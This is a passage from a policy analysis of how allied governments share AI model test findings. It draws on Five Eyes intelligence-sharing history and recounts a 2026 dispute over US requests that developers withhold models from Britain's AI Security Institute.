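A government may also hesitate to share because it doubts it will get honest information in return. In work published around 2010, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh described intelligence sharing as a bargain that either side may break. The sender can withhold its best information, or distort it to steer the receiver's decisions. The receiver can pass the information to someone the sender does not trust. Both work in secret, so each finds it hard to catch the other. *Originator control*, which requires the receiver to get the sender's consent before passing information on or putting it to a new use, restricts only the receiver.

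Withholding is especially hard to detect because an ally that never heard of a model would not know to ask why it had failed. VandeHei reports that the US administration has rejected or pulled back several models after the NSA examined them, and has kept most of this scrutiny out of public view.

Distortion matters most when a government reports on its own country's companies. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, and that an ally's test would detect it 90% of the time and never give a false positive. If the ally honestly reports finding nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to 2.4%. If the ally would hide half of its bad findings to protect the developer, the same report lowers the chance only to about 12%.

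| What the ally reports | Chance the model is dangerous, if the ally is honest | Chance the model is dangerous, if it hides half its bad findings |
|---|---|---|
| "We found nothing" | 2.4% | 12.1% |
| "We found a dangerous capability" | 100% | 100% |

A government has no reason to invent a warning about its own country's AI developer, so its allies do not need to discount one. But it might exaggerate the dangers of a foreign competitor's model, such as a Chinese one, and its allies would then have more reason to doubt its warnings about that model than its reassurances.

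Political quarrels make such suspicions worse. In *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, Scott (2026) found that officials in Brussels and Washington had become wary of working together even as their policies on AI moved closer. Scott traces much of the change to the White House's unsuccessful attempt in early 2026 to annex Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. The dispute may make a European minister less willing to act on the result of an American test of a model, even though it has no bearing on the test's accuracy.

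Walsh's remedy for mistrust was hierarchy. A powerful state can agree to share with a weaker one in return for the right to supervise its intelligence work and check that it is keeping to the agreement. This suits frontier AI poorly because the United States holds most of the information. The smaller allies therefore have the most reason to worry about what is being withheld, and they are in no position to supervise the NSA.

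AI test results are easier to verify than intelligence from spies, because a government can often rerun another country's test but usually cannot interview its spy. Once a developer releases a model, any competent institute can check whether an earlier report was accurate, and an ally that had hidden a dangerous capability would risk exposure within weeks. That should discourage lying about models that are close to release. The deterrent is weaker for models that stay inside a company, and for incident reports, since the organisation that had the incident usually controls the evidence.

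### The disclosure dilemma

Several of these reasons have the same structure, which Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* calls a *disclosure dilemma*. A state knows something that would help others enforce a shared rule, but if it reveals the information widely, other states or companies will change their behaviour in ways that harm it, which the book calls *adaptation costs*. With intelligence, the harm is usually that a target learns how it was watched. With company data, a competitor may learn a product's design or production costs.

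During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles and won a great deal of support. A CIA memorandum the following year complained that the Soviets would now "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In 1978, by contrast, the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme but did not disclose them, even though publicity would have helped other states respond. In the mid-1990s it helped set up and pay for the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, but refused to give prosecutors its intelligence linking senior leaders to atrocities.

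Governments also withhold information to protect companies, sometimes even when sharing it could help their own case. When Brazil accused Canada in 1998 of illegally subsidising its aircraft industry, Canada held back much of the information that could have helped clear it.

Carnegie and Carson propose an international organisation that can keep secrets. They argue that, for sensitive information, it should work more like a "bank vault" than the "conveyor belt" scholars had usually praised for spreading information. A state gives its evidence to a few officials, who can analyse it and act on it without releasing it. The state gets much of the benefit of disclosure while avoiding most of the drawbacks.

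A government may keep a finding from its allies because each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Suppose it would gain 2.5 units if its allies acted on the finding and lose 20 if the details became public. It would not publish the details, but it would share them with five recipients who each had a 2% chance of leaking, because its expected loss of 1.92 would be smaller than the gain. With ten such recipients, the expected loss would rise to 3.66, so it would not share. A confidential body could serve all ten allies if only a few of its staff read the details and told members what to do.

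Carnegie and Carson point out that disclosing a secret does little harm if others lack the means to exploit it or will soon learn it anyway. If rival laboratories are likely to make the encryption discoveries themselves within months, the United States risks less by briefing its allies now, and a delay would do the allies more harm.

The best evidence comes from nuclear weapons. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) compiles new data on intelligence disclosures and examines all known cases of nuclear proliferation. It finds that when the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, became better at protecting intelligence, member states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Carnegie and Carson's wider study uses statistics, interviews and archives to also cover war crimes tribunals and disputes over trade and foreign investment,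 and supports the same conclusion.

The finding about disclosure is more convincing than the one about facilities. A state that has refused to share intelligence has an obvious reason to reconsider when the recipient improves its security. Undeclared facilities could have become rarer for many other reasons, including changes in the IAEA's inspection powers and in the politics of the countries that wanted bombs. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, agrees that sharing intelligence is critical to verifying arms control agreements, but warns that it creates risks for the verification body as well as the intelligence agency. A body that relies on a few members for its evidence is exposed to the distortion Walsh described.

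Governments would have more incentive to put some AI findings in a secure vault than others. States gave the IAEA evidence of other countries' violations because they wanted someone to act on it. Much of what the American and British governments know about frontier models concerns American companies, and no treaty requires governments to report dangerous capabilities in their own companies' models. The United States and Britain would probably share findings about Chinese models first, since they have much to gain from persuading their allies about those models and would not risk losing a developer's trust.

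Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that this kind of secrecy gives power to the states with the most information, because they choose what to disclose. A government that tested most of the world's frontier models could confidentially share evidence against its rivals while leaving out its own companies' failures. An ally without access to those models would have little evidence to check those disclosures against.

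## How have intelligence alliances made sharing work, and when has it stopped?

The Five Eyes share intelligence more deeply than other alliances, largely because their agencies produce much of it together. From the 1940s, the agencies coordinated their targets, worked in each other's offices and followed common security rules. Governments have still cut partners off, often over disputes unrelated to intelligence, but most of these cuts were partial.

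### From BRUSA to the Five Eyes

In the BRUSA agreement of May 1943, the US War Department and Britain's code-breaking organisation, the Government Code and Cipher School, committed to exchange everything they learned from the signals of the German, Italian and Japanese armies and air forces. The Americans took the main responsibility for Japanese codes and the British for German and Italian ones (U.S. War Department, 1943).

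Breaking the German machine ciphers took many people, and a second centre would have made Germany more likely to discover that its ciphers were being broken. The Americans therefore agreed not to duplicate the work at home. They sent a team to Britain to solve the ciphers on British machines, and researched new methods in Washington. George Strong, the head of US Army intelligence, recommended the agreement partly because it would give his staff the experience to become independent in this field.

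Each side also promised to tell the other "without delay" if it learned that someone had compromised one of the other's codes. This was the closest BRUSA came to an incident-reporting rule, and it was easy to obey because the reporting government was revealing its partner's problem, not its own.

Britain and the United States renewed their partnership on 5 March 1946 in the agreement now called UKUSA. According to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), the agreement was extended to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956, but Filer's *Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War* (2019) describes a wider group by July 1948. These five countries became the Five Eyes.

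Canada negotiated its way into sharing signals intelligence with the United States. Minutes of the USCIB, the American board that oversaw signals intelligence, show that in 1946 a Canadian official asked for the freedom to request any special intelligence that US centres produced. In return, Canada was willing to supply any of its own material without a formal agreement. The official also proposed choosing sites for planned Canadian listening stations that would be most useful to both countries.

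### What UKUSA requires

NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955) contains a revised text from the mid-1950s, whose drafters kept changes to the original to a minimum. Britain and the United States agreed to exchange the products of six kinds of work on foreign communications:

- intercepting messages
- acquiring documents and equipment
- studying the pattern of messages, such as who contacts whom
- breaking codes
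- decoding and translating messages
- finding out how foreign communications are organised

Sharing was the default. Each agency was to send the other its intercepts, finished intelligence and technical material "continuously, currently, and without request". A party could exclude some of its products only with the other's agreement. The rule for methods was looser. Either party could withhold a technique if its special interests required it, but it had to notify the other and describe the technique well enough to convey its significance. Drafting notes in NSA (1945) confirm that the negotiators intended this difference.

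The AI testing network's members can withhold their results without telling anyone. Under UKUSA, a party that withheld something had to say so, which gave its ally a chance to object. But the withholding party judged for itself whether it had described the withheld material well enough, and the agreement provided for no outside inspector.

Britain and the United States also agreed that neither would work on signals intelligence with a third party, meaning anyone outside the United States and the Commonwealth, without the other's consent. Each had to share with the other whatever it gained from such work. Neither could reveal that the agreement existed without the other's approval.

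Canada, Australia and New Zealand ranked above third parties but below the United States and Britain. They had to accept British security regulations before they could take part. The directors of the American and British agencies decided which technical material was relevant to the three countries' work. This arrangement is close to the hierarchy Walsh recommended.

The British–US appendices of February 1946 set out the common security rules. Only people who needed a piece of intelligence for their work could see it, and only after officials had briefed them on its source and how to protect it. Each government kept a complete list of these people and told the other which departments they worked in and roughly how many there were. Neither could give the intelligence to anyone likely to use it for commercial gain. (The later text allowed this with the other party's consent.)

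By 1955 the two agencies had abandoned the wartime division of labour as a general rule. They considered it "undesirable and impracticable" to give one side sole responsibility for a major task. They exchanged proposals for eliminating duplication and agreed on new tasks as they arose. This probably took more resources than strict specialisation, but it left each country with more skills of its own to rely on if the other stopped helping.

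### Staff and shared systems

Each party kept a senior liaison officer in the other's country. These officers normally had unrestricted access to the parts of the host agency that produced signals intelligence, except those that held material the agency did not exchange. The directors could also post specialists to each other's units, and they encouraged short visits to work on particular problems.

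Integration went furthest in Melbourne, where British, Australian and New Zealand staff worked together in a signals agency under Australia's defence department. The Americans exchanged material directly with that agency.

A liaison officer who sees the work in progress can ask why a report is missing a section, which is harder to notice from written reports alone. The officer can also explain the report to officials at home, who might otherwise misread it.

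The agencies also needed secure equipment, so they built telecommunications circuits exclusively for signals intelligence, used common encryption on them and helped each other with the hardware. According to the Times Colonist's *Canada should keep its seat in the spy club*, analysts now tend to consult their partners widely before they finalise an assessment for their own government. The same article notes the partners have no formal way to check that they are not spying on each other.

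### How one document travels

Under originator control, which British officials call the control principle, a recipient needs the supplier's consent before passing information on. Suppose the NSA tells GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, that an unreleased AI model can break into a widely used hospital records system. Britain wants to warn Japan. The request would go roughly like this:

1. The NSA marks its report with a secrecy level and the countries that may see it, in this case the United States and Britain.
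2. GCHQ gives the report only to British officials who have the right clearance and need it for their work.
3. GCHQ asks the NSA for permission to tell Japan, explaining why and proposing the exact words.
4. The NSA considers whether those words could expose its source. If the finding came from a test of a company's model, it would probably ask the company too.
5. The NSA agrees, refuses or suggests safer wording. If it agrees, Japan must ask again before it tells anyone else.

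GCHQ would need similar permission to warn British hospitals, because they are not on the list either. A British report that quotes the American one carries the same restriction.

Originator control makes the NSA more willing to share, because it can let Britain read the report and still control who reads it next. But asking for permission can delay warnings. If it takes three days to get permission to share the report with Japan, and another three for Japan to get permission to warn its hospitals, the hospitals can't start installing an update for six days. Reports that combine several countries' information are even harder to release. If a report contains information from four countries and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing in time, the chance that all four agree is only 66%.

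A *sanitised version* avoids some of this delay. The supplier rewrites the finding so that nobody can work out its source, then approves it for a wider group. The British rules attached to BRUSA covered Ultra, the intelligence from high-grade enemy ciphers. A commander who wanted subordinates to act on Ultra had to turn it into an ordinary order, which could never give the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation that Ultra had revealed. In 1946 the British and American governments kept a similar rule for passing intelligence to officials who were not cleared to see it.

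Sometimes rewording was not enough to hide the source. Before attacking a specific target that Ultra had revealed, commanders had to send a reconnaissance flight or patrol so that the enemy would have another explanation for how the target was found. Britain and the United States accepted that they would sometimes be unable to use what they knew, because a brief tactical advantage did not justify risking the source.

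In the hospital example, the full report might include the model's name, the prompts and the result, which was that the model succeeded in four of ten attempts. The sanitised version might contain only a warning that current AI systems can exploit a flaw in the software and advice that hospitals install the update by Friday. A hospital needs little more than that, but Japan's AI institute would learn much less than from the full report, because it could not repeat the test or judge whether the result was a fluke.

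Removing the source can also make one finding look like several. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One positive result raises the probability of danger to 69%. If Japan receives the same result from Washington and London in different words and mistakes it for two independent tests, it will put the probability at 95%. A shared reference number would prevent this mistake without revealing who ran the test.

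### When governments cut partners off

#### New Zealand, 1985

New Zealand's Labour government, elected in 1984, refused to admit nuclear-armed or nuclear-powered ships. In early 1985 it turned away an American destroyer, the USS Buchanan. The United States then froze New Zealand out of ANZUS, their military alliance with Australia, and downgraded it from an ally to a friend, as Cronic recounts in *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985*.

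The United States suspended security cooperation with New Zealand, but New Zealand's signals agency stayed in the Five Eyes network, according to Te Ara's *Nuclear-free New Zealand*. The agency also expanded, opening an interception station at Waihopai in 1989. The United States withheld some intelligence, though how much is not public. According to a US diplomatic cable described in NBR's *US, NZ hid restoration of intelligence relationship* (2010), the United States fully restored intelligence relations only in August 2009, and officials were not to acknowledge this publicly.

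The partial cut had therefore lasted about 24 years. The wider dispute ended with a joint declaration in 2010, and in 2012 the US defence secretary lifted a ban on New Zealand warships at American bases, according to ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections. New Zealand kept its nuclear-free policy throughout.

#### Binyam Mohamed, 2008–2013

Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain, was in American custody at Guantanamo Bay when he brought a court case in London in 2008. He wanted British files that might help him defend himself before a US military commission. The judges left seven paragraphs out of their public judgment because these summarised American intelligence. The paragraphs described how US officials had deprived him of sleep, threatened him and shackled him during interviews in 2002.

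The British government had helped Binyam Mohamed's lawyers see the files, but it was still fighting over whether an English court could publish another country's intelligence against that country's wishes. In December 2009 an American court made findings about his mistreatment. Two months later the Court of Appeal ordered publication because the substance was already public. According to the Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Binyam Mohamed case* (2010), the court would otherwise have kept the paragraphs secret, and it endorsed the control principle, under which the country that supplies intelligence decides whether it can be disclosed.

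The US Director of National Intelligence's office nonetheless said that it deeply regretted the decision. In 2012 the UK Government reported that some allies, which it did not name, had introduced measures to "regulate or restrict intelligence exchanges". The Bingham Centre for the Rule of Law (2012), a legal research institute, pointed out that the government had itself said, in its proposals for changing the law, that warnings that would directly save lives were not at risk.

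Parliament responded with the Justice and Security Act 2013, which stopped courts from ordering the disclosure of sensitive intelligence in this type of claim. The Bingham Centre had worried that such a law would help the government conceal serious wrongdoing. Ministers were citing the harm to intelligence sharing to argue for the law, so they had a motive to emphasise it. Even so, the case exposed a weakness in originator control, because a government that promises to keep an ally's secret cannot guarantee that its courts will not order disclosure.

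#### Jeffrey Delisle, 2012

Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa and offered to spy, then copied secrets onto a thumb drive for years. KUNC's *A Rare Case* (2012) reports that he worked on Stone Ghost, an information-sharing system for the Five Eyes, and could therefore betray the partners' secrets as well as Canada's.

A Canadian intelligence official told the court that the country might be "cut off of certain intelligence", according to The Moscow Times' *Canadian Spy Damaged Country's Credibility*. Whether any partner did so is not public. Canada stayed in the Five Eyes, and Delisle was sentenced to 20 years in 2013. According to CTV News' *Navy spy sentenced to 20 years for selling secrets to Russia*, the head of Canada's armed forces promised better security but did not specify the changes. The partners may have decided that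 Canada was worth the risk, or quietly restricted what they sent until they were satisfied.

#### Ukraine, March 2025

The United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine in early March 2025, days after President Trump and President Zelenskyy argued in front of reporters at the White House. Sharing resumed about a week later, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

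Accounts at the time disagreed about whether the pause covered everything or left some defensive warnings in place. France said it would keep sending its own intelligence. British newspapers reported that Washington had told Britain not to pass on American material, a restriction that originator control allows a supplier to impose. Ukraine's other allies could therefore help only with intelligence from their own sources.

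Ukraine has no defence treaty with the United States, so its position was weaker than a Five Eyes member's. But it depended on American intelligence during a war, and the United States withdrew that intelligence during a political quarrel. Euronews' *Could the US cut Ukraine off from vital military intelligence again?* (2026) shows that the possibility of another cutoff was still causing concern 19 months later.

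#### Dutch and British limits, late 2025

In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they had become more careful about what they shared with the Americans. They were concerned about human rights and politicians misusing intelligence. They still described their working relationship with the CIA and NSA as good.

CNN reported the following month that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean. The US military had begun attacking such boats, and Britain reportedly considered the attacks illegal and did not want to contribute to them. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, disputed the report. Britain's other intelligence cooperation with the United States continued. Neither the Netherlands nor Britain announced an end date for its limits.

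Here the smaller partners withheld information, and they objected more to how the United States might use it than to who might read it. Similarly, an AI institute might willingly tell an ally that a model is good at hacking if the ally will use the information to repair its networks, but be reluctant if the ally's spies want to use the model.

#### A new dispute with Canada

In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *'Slap in the Face'* (2026) reported that a classified memo by the US defence secretary limited military engagement with Canada. The Pentagon also accused Canada of failing as a defence partner, in a dispute over military spending and Canada's review of its F-35 fighter jet purchase (Euronews, *Pentagon accuses Canada of failing as a credible defence partner*, 2026). Neither outlet reported a cut in intelligence sharing.

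New Zealand's experience suggests that signals intelligence could survive such a dispute. But Britain and Canada agreed only in October to send sensitive AI reporting through Five Eyes channels, and they would have reason to keep a direct route between themselves. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes a trend among US partners towards greater autonomy in intelligence.

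### How looser groups share

Most alliances exchange less than the Five Eyes do, and give their members more freedom to hold information back.

| Group | Members | What they mainly exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes | 5 states | Intercepts, methods and finished reports |
| Maximator | 5 European states | Intercepts and help with breaking ciphers |
| NATO | 32 states | Assessments that members choose to contribute; data from jointly owned aircraft |
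| Europol | Police forces of EU states | Information about crimes and suspects |
| Club de Berne | About 30 European security services | Warnings and assessments, especially on terrorism and spying |

NATO members usually share finished assessments and keep the underlying sources to themselves. All 32 member governments could read anything sent to the whole alliance, so members have good reason to send their most sensitive material directly to just a few of the others. The exception is information from surveillance aircraft that NATO members own together. No single country can claim to have originated it, so members do not have to negotiate over sharing each item.

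Europol, the EU's police agency, attaches handling codes to the information it receives. The basic code, H0, allows recipients to use the information to prevent and fight crime. H1 requires them to get the supplier's permission before using it in court, H2 requires permission before passing it on, and H3 covers any other restriction. The supplier sets these limits once, when it sends the information, so recipients don't have to ask before each use within them. An AI institute could use something like H1 to let an ally warn hospitals about a test result without letting a regulator use it as evidence against the developer.

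The Club de Berne, which dates from around 1970, is an informal forum for the heads of European domestic security services. Members choose what to share. Austria's case shows that even a loose club can put pressure on a careless member. Police raided Austria's domestic intelligence agency in 2018 and removed files, which alarmed its foreign partners. Experts from other services examined the agency's security, and an Austrian newspaper published their critical findings in 2019. Austria replaced the agency in 2021.

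Maximator is the most useful comparison because it had five members, like the Five Eyes, but did not include the United States. Denmark, Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands formed it in the late 1970s, and France joined in 1985. The Dutch computer scientist Bart Jacobs revealed its existence in 2020. Members exchanged intercepted messages and information about how foreign cipher machines worked, but generally did their own decoding. Some of those machines came from Crypto AG, a Swiss company that German and American intelligence had secretly owned and whose products they had weakened. Members benefited greatly from Germany's knowledge of them.

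### Why some alliances share more deeply

The Five Eyes alliance has few members. They have worked together for 80 years and use the same systems, and the other four depend heavily on the United States. Any of these factors could explain why they share so much, and comparing the alliance with other groups only partly shows which ones do.

Working together for a long time is not enough by itself to produce deep sharing. NATO dates from 1949 and the Club de Berne has met for more than half a century, yet neither routinely exchanges its members' raw intelligence. American dominance is not enough either, since the United States also dominates NATO. The United States was also not dominant when the deepest sharing began in 1943. Britain was ahead on German ciphers, and each country had something the other badly needed. Maximator's members shared technical secrets without the United States, although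 some of their success depended on a company that the CIA partly owned.

There is better evidence that small size helps sharing, because the two groups that shared intercepts and code-breaking methods both had five members. A small group has fewer potential leaks and can more easily agree on common rules. But governments may also keep a group small because the secrets it shares are so sensitive, in which case its size is partly a result of how much it shares.

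Joint production and shared systems are probably the main reason sharing works in intelligence alliances. The best evidence comes from NATO, whose members share intelligence more freely when it comes from aircraft they own together than when it comes from their own separate sources. Both cases involve the same 32 governments, so neither the number of members nor American dominance can explain the difference. New Zealand's signals agency also kept its place in the Five Eyes network while the United States cut most military ties with the country. Shutting the agency out completely would have deprived the other members of its stations.

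The evidence is still thin. Governments that already trust each other are more likely to build joint systems, so the systems may be a sign of trust as much as a cause of it. Joint systems also didn't stop the United States from withholding some intelligence from New Zealand for more than two decades. A common platform for testing AI models might make sharing routine, but a government could still stop sharing during a dispute.

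### Why the record may mislead

Intelligence agencies conceal their failures as well as their successes. The UKUSA text stayed secret until 2010, as AP's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* reported, and only a leaked cable revealed to the public that the United States had restored full relations with New Zealand. We know mainly about suspensions that governments announced, courts exposed or journalists discovered. Smaller cuts, such as a report that never arrives or a liaison officer no longer invited to a meeting, would usually leave no public trace.

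Historians also have much more to say about alliances that lasted. The Five Eyes have released thousands of pages about their early years, while partnerships that collapsed after a few months may have left few records. The benefits of even successful alliances are hard to measure. *The Value of Intelligence Sharing for Canada*, a Canadian Forces College paper, notes that few studies have examined what sharing is worth to a country like Canada. The declassified agreements show what governments promised, but most of the evidence about whether they kept those promises is still secret.

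The most important difference between AI safety information and signals intelligence is where it comes from. The NSA does not need a foreign army's permission to intercept its messages, and the army cannot punish the NSA for sharing them with Britain except by changing its codes. A developer can withdraw AISI's early access to its models, which in practice makes it an originator too. The ban on giving intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially also suited a time when states did the code-breaking. With frontier AI, the company that has to fix a problem usually competes with other companies in allied countries, and it may be the one that told its government about the problem.

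## What happened when Washington asked companies to hold models back from British testers?

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them, and in October it reportedly withdrew the request. British officials have confirmed both events. The only American explanation comes from an official who spoke anonymously.

### American control before the dispute

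The US government had been tightening its control over the most capable models since June. On 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked many requests on subjects such as hacking. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers would get Mythos 5, through Project Glasswing, a programme the company ran "in collaboration with the US government".

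Three days later the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

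AISI had helped test those safeguards in the weeks before the launch, alongside the US government and private testers. The order, as Anthropic described it, would have covered most of AISI's staff. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. By late July, AISI was running Mythos 5 in the hacking test that led to AISI's own incident.

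OpenAI also accepted limits. On 26 June it said it would release its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the administration had approved, as the administration had requested. The company objected that such a process should not "become the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

These events are on the record, but the next claim comes from two unnamed people. CNBC cited them on 17 July in reporting that the administration was now dictating which companies and other bodies could use new frontier models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the CNBC story, also reports a White House official's denial that the administration approves private companies' releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, adds that the White House called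 participation voluntary. The sources' account and the White House's are compatible, since a government can leave the release to the company and still choose the customers, as OpenAI said the government had done in June.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released the next pair of models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without first giving Mythos 5.1 to AISI. Drawing on a Financial Times report, Jones (2026) wrote in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic had announced that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible".

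AISI still tested at least one dangerous model that same week, OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September and rated "critical" for hacking ability. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic. But Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports British fears that only Washington would get to review frontier models.

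On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which handles cybersecurity policy at the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US had reviewed them. Politico's sources were one person familiar with the matter and one senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

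The American official gave two reasons, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The first was to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models. The second was that "they're American companies", and the official added that this had been US policy for every new frontier model. The security reason stops applying once the systems are secure, but the second reason is closer to a claim of ownership and has no obvious end date.

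AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, and Kommersant's *США уступили Британии* (2026), citing Politico, says that the companies did not object. Although a request is easier to refuse than an order, the companies had good reason to comply, because in June the government had shown that it could take a model off the market within hours.

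Nobody has published the date of the request. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the request prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. If so, officials must have made it by 1 September, more than three weeks before Politico found out. That is possible, since the American official described a standing policy. But Anthropic may instead have been following an earlier arrangement that covered only Mythos.

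### The reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind after lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister. According to Butcher, the restored access covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reports of the original request named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unclear whether AISI ever lost access to Google DeepMind's models.

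Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would keep testing models before release, and said Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure this. He was "very confident" AISI could test the latest models, but did not promise the arrangement would last. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the reversal, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

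The commonly quoted 17 days is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and the restriction probably lasted longer. If AISI had to wait for the reversal to get Mythos 5.1, it waited at least 40 days after the launch.

### What AISI could still test

AISI could still test part of what it had lost access to. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 went on general sale on 1 September, so any customer could test its general ability and try to break its safeguards. Customers could even use it to search source code for security flaws.

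But a tester using Fable 5.1 could not easily find out what the model could do without its safeguards. Suppose AISI had set it 100 hacking tasks, and it had solved 20, failed 20 and refused 60. The unrestricted model's score could then be anywhere from 20 to 80. AISI could narrow that range by getting around the safeguards, but this takes time, and by then the model would already be on sale.

Other outside evaluators had seen more than AISI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, tested whether the model could speed up AI research. In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain. AISI therefore missed a model that Anthropic considered somewhat riskier than its earlier ones.

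| Model | Released in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? | What could AISI do afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | It helped test Fable 5's safeguards | The June order barred foreign nationals; AISI was using Mythos 5 by late July |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Not public | Test the version on general sale |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to vetted users | No | No access in late September; later access not public |
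| OpenAI's Astra | 3 September | It tested Astra in the week of release | Not public |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Probably not Opus 5.5; unclear for OpenAI's models | Test the released versions |
| Mythos 5.2 | By 11 November | Not public | Not public |

The source for the 22 September row is Kelly, who counts Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had declined to submit within a month. All three of those models had launched two days before Politico's report, so it was already too late to evaluate any of them before deployment.

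Mythos 5.2 was an early chance to see whether the October promise held. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's system card, lists a METR report on the model's capabilities. It remains unclear whether AISI also had the model before its release. Narayan's assurance was general, and outsiders cannot easily check it because the British government does not usually comment on individual tests.

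### Precedence, exclusion or confusion

The United States may have only wanted to test the models first. The American official described it that way, and a government has an obvious interest in examining its own companies' models before foreigners do. A quick reversal also fits this explanation, because a policy about the order of testing can end once the first review is over.

If the US tests a model first and the release date does not move, an ally can still be shut out of testing before release. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 May and plans to release it on 31 May. If the US review takes 10 days, AISI has 20 days left. If it takes 30 days, the most that June's executive order requests from developers, AISI gets the model on release day.

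Mythos 5.1 fits this explanation less well. American organisations were already using it by 1 September, so the US government had presumably finished any review it wanted before release. More than three weeks later, AISI still had no access. The administration could answer that securing US systems takes longer than reviewing a model, because organisations need time to find and fix flaws in those systems. That would justify a longer wait, but the wait would also leave British organisations exposed for longer.

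A less friendly interpretation is that Washington was using its position to exclude an ally. The June order treated allied and hostile foreigners alike, and Kommersant reports that Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. The two governments also disagreed about regulation. Butcher notes that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had promised at the UN to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue common safety standards, while Trump wanted companies to largely police themselves. But the theory of hold-up would predict that the United States demanded something in return for access, and no public account describes such a demand. The United States also restored access within weeks, whereas its intelligence dispute with New Zealand lasted decades.

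The third possibility is that American officials had not agreed among themselves. The Commerce Department, CAISI, the NSA and the Office of the National Cyber Director all had a role in testing models or controlling access to them. AISI helped test Fable 5 before its launch and Astra in the week of its release, which would be odd if the policy had been to hold every new frontier model back from Britain. US agencies might have finished with both models first, but nobody has said so. The White House had also kept its testing framework secret, so neither developers nor allies could look up the rule.

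Better evidence could separate these explanations:

| What to look for | If the US wanted to go first | If the US wanted to exclude Britain | If US agencies failed to coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AISI gets a new model | After a US review of fixed length, but before release | After release, or only in return for a concession | At different stages, depending on the developer |
| What American officials told Britain | The reason and the end date, in advance | A demand, or no end date | Different things, depending on the office |
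| Who else could use the model meanwhile | Only US government testers | Many American organisations, but no allied testers | No consistent pattern |

The most useful documents would be the request and records of when American and British testers each received Astra and Mythos 5.1. If US agencies had cleared Astra before AISI got it but were still examining Mythos 5.1 in late September, the official's account would look much stronger.

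On present evidence, the administration probably wanted to test models first but had no clear rule for when allies could test them. It remains plausible that the administration meant to exclude British testers from Mythos 5.1 altogether. Either way, AISI is in a weak position because it cannot tell at the time whether a delay will last two weeks or two years.

### Does an ally need its own access?

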